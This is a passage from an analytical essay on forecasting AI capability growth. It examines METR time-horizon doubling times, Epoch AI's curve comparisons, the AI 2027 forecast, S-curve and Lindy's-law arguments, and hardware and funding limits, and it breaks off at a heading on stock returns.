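Comparing the first row with the last makes little sense, because a six-year average hides any change in its last two years. The November doubling time from Kinniment and colleagues is shorter than January's for models since 2023 but longer than January's for models since 2024, so there is no clear sign that doubling times shortened during 2026.

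The measured growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. For models since 2023, METR's old tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days and its new ones gave 131 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for recent models, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend.

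For the same reason, comparing horizons from different sets of tasks is not a sound way to calculate growth. In November 2026 the best public models reached 27 hours on METR's new tasks, about five times the January figure for Claude Opus 4.5. That would be 2.3 doublings in about a year, or one every five months, which is slower than METR's estimate of the trend. The most likely explanation is that the two sets of tasks give different horizons for the same model.

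### The speed-up of 2024

METR's 2026 estimates for individual models show more clearly when growth changed. The table lists these estimates for some well-known models, and its last column assumes steady growth between each pair.

| Earlier model | Later model | Months between releases | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) | GPT-4o (about 6 minutes) | 14 | 18 |
| GPT-4o (about 6 minutes) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes) | 9.4 | 2.8 |
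| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes) | Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes) | 9 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (about 5 hours) | Claude Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours) | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The horizon has grown roughly as it would if the trend had a kink. Progress was very slow from early 2023 to the spring of 2024, and then the horizon grew tenfold in nine months. Part of this burst may be an artefact, because it took models through most of the flat stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, where the horizon can grow quickly without much improvement in ability. The growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 happened entirely above that range. It was a little slower than the burst but still almost twice as fast as the old 7-month trend, with a doubling time close to the 3.6 months that METR reported a year later.

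Opus 4.6 seemed to break the pattern in February 2026, but the evidence for a break was weak. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the confidence interval for its time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do almost all the tasks, so a few more or fewer successes could move the estimate by hours. METR also found a mistake in its fitting method, and correcting it cut the estimate from 14.5 hours to 12. Commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noticed that GPT-5.3 got a shorter horizon than its predecessor, GPT-5.2, right after Opus 4.6 nearly tripled the figure for Opus 4.5. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, suggested that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact of having too few hard tasks. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

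In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. Seven weeks later, the result for Opus 4.6 led Cotra to call this forecast much too conservative. In November, METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is close to the original forecast, although it was measured on different tasks and the year was not quite over.

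Errors in the human times are a less serious problem for the trend. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for them changes doubling times by less than 10%, so they can't explain a fall from 7 months to less than 4. Errors that grow with task length are an exception. METR estimated the times for most of its longest tasks instead of measuring them. A statistician who works with METR recalled hearing that, where both figures exist, only about 60% of estimates are within a factor of three of the measured time. If the estimates for the longest tasks were typically double the true times, one of the recent doublings would not be real.

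### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

A flexible curve can fit past data well just by following the noise. In April 2026, Epoch AI therefore compared curves by how well they predicted later results, using four measures of AI capability:

- the ECI, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index of mathematical ability, which Epoch AI built from several maths benchmarks
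- a similar index built from WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, $y$ is the score, $t$ is the time in years, and each curve has its own constants. Epoch AI named the curves for how the score changes over time. For the time horizon, the score is the logarithm of the horizon, so the last column shows what each name means for the horizon in minutes.

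| Epoch AI's name | Formula | Growth of the time horizon in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | $a + bt$ | exponential |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and other models | two exponentials, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise linear | one line, or two that meet at a break | exponential, with at most one kink |
| Log-augmented linear | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | mildly super-exponential |
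| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | super-exponential |
| Power law | $a + b(t + t_0)^p$, with $p > 1$ | super-exponential |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | an exponential of an exponential |
| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | infinite at a finite date |

For the time horizon, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024 and measured the errors in its predictions for later models. It then added the next model, refitted the curves, and repeated this until the data ran out. The other measures started from later dates. Epoch AI decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months, which it considered long enough for a useful forecast but short enough to test with the limited history of data.

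Frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, so Epoch AI ran the test on four versions of each dataset. One contained only models that set a new record, another contained only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two used a value for every day. Epoch AI also dropped single models or short stretches of data to see whether this changed which curve did best. The main conclusions were the same in all four versions.

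Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the time horizon and the maths index had sped up, compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. Across these three measures, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Several super-exponential curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

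WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. WeirdML gives models five tries at submitting working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. But the data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change in trend.

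Epoch AI's main caveat is that the three accelerating measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, which companies have worked especially hard to improve. Reinforcement learning needs answers that can be checked, and computers can check them in both fields. Progress on tasks without such a check may not have sped up comparably. WeirdML's result makes the caveat a little more worrying. Its code can also be checked automatically, so checkable answers may not be enough to speed up progress if companies don't train for the type of task.

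The test is better at detecting a speed-up than at showing what came after it. If the doubling time drops from 7 months to 3, the horizon quadruples in six months instead of growing 1.8-fold, and that difference is visible even in rough data. But in the worked example near the start, the horizons under constant and shrinking doubling times were only a few percent apart after six months. So if the reasoning split predicts better, that is good evidence of a break but only weak evidence against continuing acceleration.

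The split also has a built-in advantage, because Epoch AI specified which models were reasoning models. That is reasonable if reasoning caused the speed-up, but Epoch AI notes that companies also began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer within the same few months, so the label may be a proxy for any of these changes.

If a one-off change caused the faster growth, growth should eventually slow again. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that a slowdown would start in 2026, and in one of its projections the doubling time returned to 7 months by the end of that year. METR's November estimate shows no such slowdown.

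Continuing acceleration would require at least one further speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) may have found one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports its central estimate as a doubling in the pace of progress since October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems.) Because the time horizon grows exponentially as the ECI rises linearly, a doubled pace on the ECI should halve the horizon's doubling time. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months for public models is far more than half of the 3.7 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, but an average over several years would show a recent speed-up only faintly.

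### Equally good fits with different forecasts

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis from early 2026, reached a more sceptical conclusion than Epoch AI did. It uses the individual task results to jointly estimate each model's ability, each task's difficulty, and the path of ability over time. It also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

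The reanalysis tried four shapes for the path of ability. A straight line means exponential growth in the horizon, a quadratic curve means super-exponential growth, a power law can be either, and a saturating curve levels off. All four fitted about equally well, including on a standard score for predicting results left out of the fit. Their forecasts were very different:

| Path of ability | 50% horizon reaches one month | 50% horizon reaches 125 years |
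|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |

The dates in brackets are 95% intervals. The straight line and the quadratic give dates 10 months apart for a one-month horizon and more than two and a half years apart for a 125-year horizon, a length that comes from the AI Futures Project's forecasts of fully automated coding. The saturating curve almost never reaches either length. Each interval holds only if its curve is the right one, so uncertainty about the shape makes the plausible range much wider than any single row shows.

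The reanalysis also fitted a curve with a finite-time singularity. A Bayesian fit starts with a range of plausible dates for the singularity, called the prior, and uses the data to narrow or shift it. Here the range hardly changed, so the data contain almost no information about when a singularity would occur, or whether one will. Any date taken from such a fit comes from the prior.

When the power law was free to bend either way, however, it bent upwards, and the reanalysis found no support for growth slower than exponential. This does not show that growth will keep accelerating, because a smooth curve fitted across a kink also bends upwards. The data have a visible kink when METR's older measurements are included, and a single smooth curve does not fit it well. The reanalysis did not fit two lines with a break between them, the type of model that did best in Epoch AI's test.

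It also raised a problem with 80% horizons, which can mean the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time either on a task of average difficulty or on one picked at random. The second is much shorter if difficulty varies a lot, because very hard tasks lower the success rate more than easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizons were 21 minutes and less than 1 minute. The statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, so such estimates depend heavily on how one handles uncertain task lengths. The two definitions give the same 50% horizon, so the forecasts above don't depend on the choice. At 80%, picking tasks at random delays the forecast dates by roughly 10 to 20 months, but this gives little evidence about the shape of growth because it shifts the whole curve.

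### A mistaken hyperbolic fit

Soon after METR measured GPT-5 in August 2025, a forum user reported that a hyperbolic curve fitted the time horizons much better than an exponential. The curve was

$$H = \frac{C}{(t^* - t)^q}$$

where $H$ is the horizon, $t^*$ the date of the singularity, and $C$ and $q$ are constants. (In the notation used earlier for hyperbolic growth, $q = 1/\varepsilon$.) With $q = 1$ the average squared error was a third of the exponential's. The singularity would then come on 6 November 2025. With $q = 2$ it would come in May 2026, and with $q = 3$ in November 2026.

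A reader who checked the code found that it fitted the hyperbola by minimising squared errors in the horizons, but the exponential by minimising squared errors in their logarithms. The code then compared how well both curves fitted the horizons themselves, which favoured the hyperbola because only the hyperbola had been fitted on that scale.

The difference is large because squared errors in minutes depend almost entirely on the longest horizons. Missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by 10% is an error of about 14 minutes, while missing a 5-minute horizon by half is an error of 2.5 minutes. After squaring, the first counts 30 times as much as the second. If the errors were measured in logarithms, the second would count far more. When the reader fitted the exponential in the same way as the hyperbola, the exponential's total error was 0.107, against 0.141 for the hyperbola with $q = 2$. The forum user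 confirmed the mistake and put a correction at the top of the post.

There had been a clue in the original results. The fit kept improving as $q$ went up, until $q$ reached about 40. A hyperbola with a very large $q$ is almost an exponential, because

$$\left(1 - \frac{gt}{q}\right)^{-q} \to e^{gt} \quad \text{as } q \to \infty$$

The data favoured the exponential all along. The forum user had excluded high values of $q$ because exponents in physics are usually close to 1, which left the versions with an early singularity. The predicted singularity dates for $q = 1$, 2 and 3 have all passed, and the time horizons METR measures are still finite.

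### The AI 2027 forecast

The *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025 came with a more careful super-exponential forecast, and there are now enough results to check its early part. Its model estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extended METR's time-horizon trend until the horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder. The forecasters gave 45% weight to super-exponential growth.

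The forecast depends heavily on how fast the doubling times shrink. In the earlier worked example, making each doubling 10% shorter than the last led to infinity after 40 months, but making each 20% shorter would take only 20 months. The data available in April 2025 could not show which rate was closer to the truth, or whether doubling times were shrinking at all. METR's researchers had left super-exponential forecasts out of their paper partly because they saw no way to make one without relying heavily on prior beliefs.

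In June 2025 a writer and physicist known as titotal published a critique arguing that many different curves fit the past horizons, and that the forecasters had too little reason to prefer theirs. The model also gave implausible values for earlier years when run backwards. Titotal wanted a model to have "strong conceptual justifications or empirical validation with existing data" before people based decisions on it. Titotal offered no alternative forecast, arguing that precise dates would only make people overconfident.

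The forecasters' *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts that many curves fit the data, and that a bug in how the model handled faster AI research explained much of its failure when run backwards. Fixing the bug delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by 9 months. All the corrections, including those from another critic, moved the median of the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

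The forecasters still defend super-exponential growth, and now think they should have given it more than a 45% chance, mainly because of the infinite-horizon argument and the idea that planning skills carry over from one long task to another. Neither reason comes from the trend in the data. They also argue that such models are useful because people have to make decisions that depend on the timing of AI anyway, such as whether to go to law school, and a flawed model may be better than intuition alone. This is a fair defence of modelling in general, but it is less help in deciding how much to trust a particular date, since correcting a few errors can move that date by more than two years.

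The forecasters also state their claim in terms of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Each time effective compute grows by a given factor, horizons would grow by a larger factor than the time before. This leads to super-exponential growth over time only if effective compute keeps growing at a steady rate or faster. Slower growth in horizons over time could therefore mean that the claim is wrong, or just that companies added computing power more slowly.

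The early results were behind the published curve. In tdo's discussion, one commenter read the curve as reaching an 80% horizon of about 4 hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5 managed 25 minutes in August. Another pointed out that in the scenario, scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, reached 85% by the end of August, when the best model had 75%. One of the forecasters replied that the curve was a simplified version of their forecasting model, but that it was reasonable to judge them on it. He or she added that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the forecasting model's own path to a superhuman coder in March 2027.

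The gap did not close by the end of the year. Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of about 42 minutes, less than a fifth of the 4 hours on the curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 15 minutes nine months earlier, so the horizon doubled roughly every six months, close to METR's original trend. At 50% reliability, the doubling time between the same two models was 3.7 months. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* read the 80% plot as stagnation after GPT-4, then a rapid rise with reinforcement learning, then a return to the old slope from OpenAI's o3 onwards. If that reading is right, reasoning models raised the 80% horizon once, and changed the growth rate lastingly only at 50%. METR says the long-run trends at the two levels are very similar, so the difference in 2025 may be noise.

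Results from 2026 are also below the *AI 2027* curve. Naam compared the original scenario with the 80% horizons of AI on real work inside companies, and found that its curve was 111 times too high for OpenAI and 114 times too high for Google. Most of that gap comes from the difference between benchmarks and real work, because benchmark-based estimates for the same models were also 33 and 41 times too high. The *AI 2027* curve is therefore about three times higher than the benchmark estimates, which is a delay of about six months at recent growth rates.

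Mowshowitz puts the acceleration in AI research that METR found at Anthropic several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario's timeline, although time horizons are behind it.

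## The argument that AI progress will follow an S-curve

Many people who doubt forecasts like *AI 2027* rely on a general point: nothing grows exponentially for ever, so AI progress must eventually bend into an S-curve. The point is sound, but people use it to support three different claims:

1. Growth in AI capability will end some day.
2. It will end before AI reaches a given level, such as completing a year-long project.
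3. It is already slowing.

The first claim is close to certain, because chips, energy and money are finite. The other two need evidence of their own. Suppose the time horizon follows an S-curve, doubled every 3.6 months at first, and has now reached 27 hours, the figure METR reported in November 2026. If the ceiling is 40 hours, all three claims are true, and the horizon is already two thirds below its original exponential. If the ceiling is 1,000 hours, the horizon never reaches a working year of 2,000 hours, but it is still less than 3% below the exponential, a gap too small for any current test to detect. If the ceiling is 10 million hours, the horizon passes a working year in autumn 2028, just as it would with no ceiling, and reaches its inflection point in 2032.

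*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies the same reasoning to hyperbolic growth. A hyperbola would probably stop fitting sooner than an exponential, but not necessarily at a lower level of capability. If the plateau is many orders of magnitude above the starting point, a hyperbola that fits only briefly can still describe a very large increase in capability.

### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

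The most detailed case for the third claim is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, which Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania posted in February 2026. They took the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), and fitted the curve

$$h = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)$$

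where $h$ is the 50% time horizon, $d$ the release date and $\gamma$ the ceiling. The other two constants set the steepness and the midpoint. The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, so the monthly gains in the horizon would already have been shrinking for eight months. Kwa and colleagues had also considered an S-curve, but their inflection point was far in the future.

The choice of scale probably explains much of the disagreement. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, as in the mistaken hyperbolic fit of August 2025. The longest horizons dominate such errors, so the years in which horizons grew from seconds to minutes can have almost no effect on the fit, and the five models released in 2025 largely determine the curve's three constants.

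Fitting in minutes makes sense for predicting the next model's horizon to within a few minutes. But it discards most of the evidence about whether growth has been exponential, because whether growth is exponential depends on the ratios between horizons.

### Base models and reasoning

Ge and colleagues also offer a reason for a plateau. They split capability into the base model, which learns from large amounts of data, and the reasoning ability that later training adds:

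$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

Here $b$ and $r$ are separate S-curves over time, and $r$ applies only to models trained to reason. In the paper's account, base models improved exponentially until scaling became too expensive, and reasoning then kept overall growth going. The fitted inflection point for base models is 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. For reasoning, it is 6 June 2026, four months after the paper appeared.

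Nearly all the models on their list after November 2024 are reasoning models, so the data rarely show the base curve alone. The same horizons could come from a flattening base with fast-improving reasoning or from a steadily improving base with slower gains from reasoning. The two inflection dates therefore depend heavily on the assumption that both parts follow S-curves.

The paper also tests exponentials and splines for $b$ and $r$. The errors below are square roots of the mean squared errors in its error table, and assume that horizons are in minutes, as in METR's data.

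| Curve | Mean squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two-part model with S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two-part model with splines | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single S-curve has by far the lowest error, but it has the same unfair advantage as the hyperbola of August 2025, because it is the only one of the five that Ge and colleagues fitted by minimising this error. They fitted the two-part models to the chance of success on each task. This makes a large difference for the two-part exponential model in the bottom row. With $\gamma_2$ close to zero, that model becomes an ordinary exponential like METR's, so it could have matched METR's error, but its error is eight times as large because it was fitted to a different measure. Ge and colleagues themselves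 say the comparison isn't fair, and all the errors are calculated on the same data that they used to fit the curves.

### What the paper claimed and what happened next

Ge and colleagues state their claim more strongly in some places than in others. They write in the abstract that the data do not support exponential growth, and in the conclusion they describe progress as "plateauing or possibly linear". Elsewhere, they call continued exponential growth plausible and describe their work as "a compelling alternative rather than a definitive rebuttal". They also say that the data alone can't rule out either shape and that they are not offering a rigorous forecast. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but repeats that disclaimer. It also calls for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

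The single S-curve did badly almost at once. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the curve's inflection point with a horizon of 137 minutes, so if the curve passes close to GPT-5, its ceiling can't be much above 4.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4.8 hours on the same set of tasks. METR had published a result for that model on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper appeared, but the paper's list stops at GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Opus 4.6 followed in February with a horizon of about 12 hours. Its confidence interval is wide, but Cotra gives the lower bound as 5.3 hours, which is still above 4.6.

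The two-part model allows more growth, and its projection stays close to METR's original exponential until about 3 July 2026. After its second inflection point, each part can at most double, so the horizon can grow less than fourfold. A 7-month doubling time starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a horizon of about 5 hours in July 2026, so the two-part model's ceiling is below roughly 20 hours. Public models reached 27 hours in November, although on different tasks. METR's original exponential was also too slow, since Opus 4.6 passed 5 hours five months earlier than it projected.

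These results are evidence against a plateau in 2025 or 2026, but they are consistent with a later one. Neither these results, METR's latest doubling time, nor Epoch AI's comparison of curves supports the third claim.

### Stacked S-curves

The paper's theorem has held up better than its forecast. It concerns $k$ technologies that each follow an S-curve, with inflection points evenly spaced at $\alpha, 2\alpha, \ldots, k\alpha$, and that multiply together:

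$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \sigma(x - i\alpha), \qquad \alpha \ge 2$$

Long before its inflection point, each factor grows like $e^x$, so the product grows like $e^{kx}$. Once a factor has flattened it stays near 1 and contributes no more growth, but the others keep going. After the last inflection point, $f$ is between 1/4 and 1 and can't rise much further. In between, it follows approximately

$$f(x) \approx \exp\left(-\frac{\alpha}{2}\Big(k - \frac{x}{\alpha}\Big)^2\right)$$

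The growth rate falls continuously until the final inflection point, although Ge and colleagues summarise this as exponential progress up to then. Taking the logarithm of the formula and differentiating gives a rate of $k - x/\alpha$, which drops steadily to zero. With three technologies and $x$ in years, the doubling time is 2.8 months at first, about 4.2 months after the first technology flattens, and about 8.3 months after the second. On a rough chart this might look like a straight line, but the growth can never speed up, whereas METR's trend did in 2024.

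The theorem has no speed-ups because all its technologies are growing from the start. A method that nobody has invented yet contributes nothing, so its factor should begin at 1, rise for a while and then level off, as the term $1 + \gamma_2 r$ does in the two-part model. Suppose each new method multiplies the time horizon by ten before it levels off. If one arrives every two years, the horizon doubles every 7.2 months on average, with faster and slower periods around the trend. If one arrives every year, the doubling time is 3.6 months. These numbers are illustrative, though they happen to be close to METR's earliest and latest estimates.

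Both sides can use this model. People who expect growth to continue can argue that new methods have always replaced those that reached their limits, as happened for decades with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* dates the landmarks leading to current models to the 1950s (neural networks), 1967 (networks with several layers), 2010 (modern deep learning), 2017 (the transformer, the design behind today's language models), 2022 (chatbots trained on human feedback) and 2024 (reasoning). The gaps between landmarks since 1967 have been 43, 7, 5 and 2 years.

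A sceptic can reply that growth stops soon after new methods stop appearing, and that this is hard to predict from the curve because the last burst of growth looks like the earlier ones. The shrinking gaps between landmarks are also weaker evidence than they seem, because people remember recent advances in more detail and may count smaller ones as landmarks. Ge and colleagues leave it to experts in AI research to judge whether another method as powerful as reasoning is on its way.

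### Failed forecasts of a slowdown

The writer Scott Alexander replied to the S-curve argument in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). One of his examples is a trend that did plateau, the air speed record. It rose through three or four generations of engines, each of which improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The last generation reached about 3,500 km/h, and that record still stands because nobody had enough economic reason to develop the next.

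In Alexander's other examples, forecasters expected a plateau much too early. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would level off, but in many countries they kept falling at the same pace. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly projected that the growth of solar power would level off, but it kept growing at about the same rate. Alexander ranks the S-curve of Ge and colleagues first among the examples and includes a chart comparing it with the next model released.

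Alexander picked these cases because the forecasts failed, so they can't tell us how often such forecasts fail. A list of forecasters who missed a real slowdown could be just as long. They do show that knowing a trend must end is little help in dating the end. The birth-rate case is especially clear, because a birth rate can't fall below zero, and the forecasters still got the timing wrong for years. (South Korea's may finally have levelled off in 2025, according to Alexander.)

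### Lindy's law and the 22% figure

Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it. Epidemiologists can forecast the peak of an epidemic if they know how fast the disease spreads and how many people can catch it. For a trend that nobody understands, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

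The derivation assumes that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. Let $T$ be its age so far and $L$ its total lifespan. The elapsed fraction $T/L$ is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least $s$ more years if $L \ge T + s$, which is the same as $T/L \le T/(T+s)$. Therefore

$$P(\text{trend ends within } s \text{ years}) = 1 - \frac{T}{T+s} = \frac{s}{T+s}$$

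Alexander dates the current era of AI to 2019, so $T = 7$. The chance that it ends within two years ($s = 2$) is 2/9, or 22%. For $s = 7$ the chance is one half, so the median remaining life is seven years.

Alexander describes seven years as the average, but under this formula the mean remaining life is infinite, because a few trends last extremely long. A steeper distribution from the same family, $P(\text{lasts } s \text{ more years}) = (T/(T+s))^2$, has a mean of exactly seven years. It gives a 40% chance that the trend ends within two years.

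The starting date matters even more. The table applies the original formula to several possible starts, as of May 2026.

| Start of the trend | Age in years | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks, about 1955 | 71 | 3% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 11% |
| The transformer, 2017 | 9 | 18% |
| Alexander's choice, 2019 | 7 | 22% |
| Reasoning models, September 2024 | 1.7 | 54% |

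There is a good case for using the last row. Alexander says a trend's age should be counted from when it last changed shape, which was around 2024 on METR's and Epoch AI's measures. The 78% chance of lasting two more years then applies to the older seven-year trend, which doubled about every 7 months. The faster trend is much younger, so Lindy's law gives it a roughly even chance of lasting another two years. The formula counts any change of shape as the end of a trend, including a further speed-up.

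The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful, because people argue about a trend when it has become dramatic, which may happen late in its life. If we only looked at trends in the second half of their lives, the 22% would become 44%. If trends attract attention early, it would be lower. So Lindy's law is useful mainly against someone who is confident, without giving a reason, that the trend is about to end. It can't support a precise probability, and it becomes less relevant once we know something about the causes of growth.

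### Limits on chips, power, data and money

Computing power is the best understood of those causes. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that developers could probably train a model with $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations by 2030. That is about 10,000 times GPT-4's training run, and the increase from 2024's models would be similar to that from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch AI expected electric power to be the first limit, followed by chip manufacturing. Delays in moving data between and within chips would not limit training runs until they reached $3 \times 10^{30}$ to $10^{32}$ operations, at least 15 times the 2030 estimate.

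By late 2026, chip components seemed a tighter limit than power. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in October that the supply of substrates (the boards that chips sit on) and memory was the hardest to expand, according to Li Jia (2026), in *SemiAnalysis创始人深度解析*. Data-centre builders can partly get around a weak grid with their own gas turbines or fuel cells, but new chip, packaging and substrate plants take 24 to 36 months to build, according to Bao Yilong (2026), in *AI瓶颈大辩论*. Suppliers began their main expansion only after receiving firm long-term orders around the start of 2026, so most of the new output will arrive in 2028. One analyst in that article expects supply to be tightest in 2027 and to remain slightly short afterwards, while another expects a glut.

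Power may still become the main limit later. *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon* (Amir, 2026) describes a Gartner forecast that access to power could cap AI data centres by 2030. Larger data centres also take longer to build. xAI built its 300-megawatt Colossus cluster in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that sites of more than a gigawatt will take one to three years, and Meta's Hyperion cluster may take four or five.

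The leading companies have increased their computing power faster than the industry by taking a bigger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of operational AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If both companies started from 20% and kept quadrupling while the world total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. If the world total only doubled each year, they would reach 80% in two years. After that they could grow only as fast as the whole industry. To keep up fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its annual spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

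Investors seem unlikely to pay for that. On 13 November 2026, SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of spending on AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models. The figures below come from *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) and *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026).

| Year | Forecast spending | Growth on previous year | Cut from previous forecast |
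|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $627 billion | 60% | 19% |
| 2028 | $758 billion | 21% | 28% |
| 2029 | $796 billion | 5% | 41% |
| 2030 | $923 billion | 16% | 40% |

The main reasons were slower growth in AI companies' revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and more cautious lenders. Delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American data centres mattered less. Patel described the financing problem in October, saying that some smaller cloud companies were paying almost 15% on unsecured bonds and that a one-gigawatt data centre cost over $60 billion, up from about $40 billion in 2024.

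SemiAnalysis also expects prices to fall, so growth in computing power should slow less than growth in spending. 456X Semi-AI reports that the total area of the chips still grows by 80% in 2028 and 57% in 2029, and each square millimetre will probably provide more computing power. Such forecasts are also unstable, as SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2029 fell by 41% from the version it had published 11 days earlier. Spending also depends partly on AI itself, since a model that earned much more would attract more investment.

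Estimates of the data limit differ more. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum comment, says text data will plausibly be too scarce for the computing power of 2026 and very likely too scarce for that of 2028–2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that developers will get around the shortage with images, audio, video and synthetic data. Reasoning training makes the limit harder to estimate because models can learn from their own successful attempts, at least where computers can check the answers.

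These estimates suggest that chip supply is the main limit until about 2028 and that money becomes more important after that. They point to slower growth more than to a ceiling. Epoch AI expects no "wall" in 2029, because even flat spending would add to the stock of chips for years and researchers could keep improving their methods. *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that six years' worth of scaling would take 20 to 25 years. If time horizons depended on computing power alone, a doubling time of 3.6 months would lengthen to between 11 and 14 months.

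Whether the slowdown would keep AI below a given level depends on how far AI gets before the slowdown starts. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches a working year in autumn 2028, around the time these limits start to slow growth. If it doubles every 7 months, as it did earlier, it would reach a working year only in mid-2030, and the limits could delay that by years.

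## Stock markets and technology trends as models for AI progress

METR's record of time horizons covers only seven years, so people also compare AI progress with trends that have much longer records. American share prices fluctuate from month to month but have grown at a fairly steady percentage rate for more than a century. The cost of computing has fallen for decades, despite many predictions that the decline would end. If AI progress is similar, a few slow months or one disappointing model should hardly change forecasts.

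The argument has three steps:

1. Some quantities move erratically over months but grow at a steady percentage rate over decades.
2. For such a quantity, a short setback is weak evidence that the long-run rate has changed.
3. AI capability is such a quantity.

Step 2 follows from step 1 if the monthly noise is large compared with the monthly growth. Step 3 is the doubtful one, because many things rise steadily for a while and then stop rising.

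The stock-market version has no standard statement in the literature on AI forecasting, but the technology version is common. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace it from the computer scientist Vernor Vinge in the 1980s to Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wrote in 2021 of "Moore's Law for everything". O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, compare AI's doubling times with Moore's law and extrapolate to models about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 by 2030. (They count capability in minutes of task length and assume a 7-month doubling time.)

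One episode in the history of AI fits the argument well. Time horizons grew very slowly in the year before growth sped up in 2024, and anyone who announced a plateau during that year was soon proved wrong.

### Stock returns and the markets that failed

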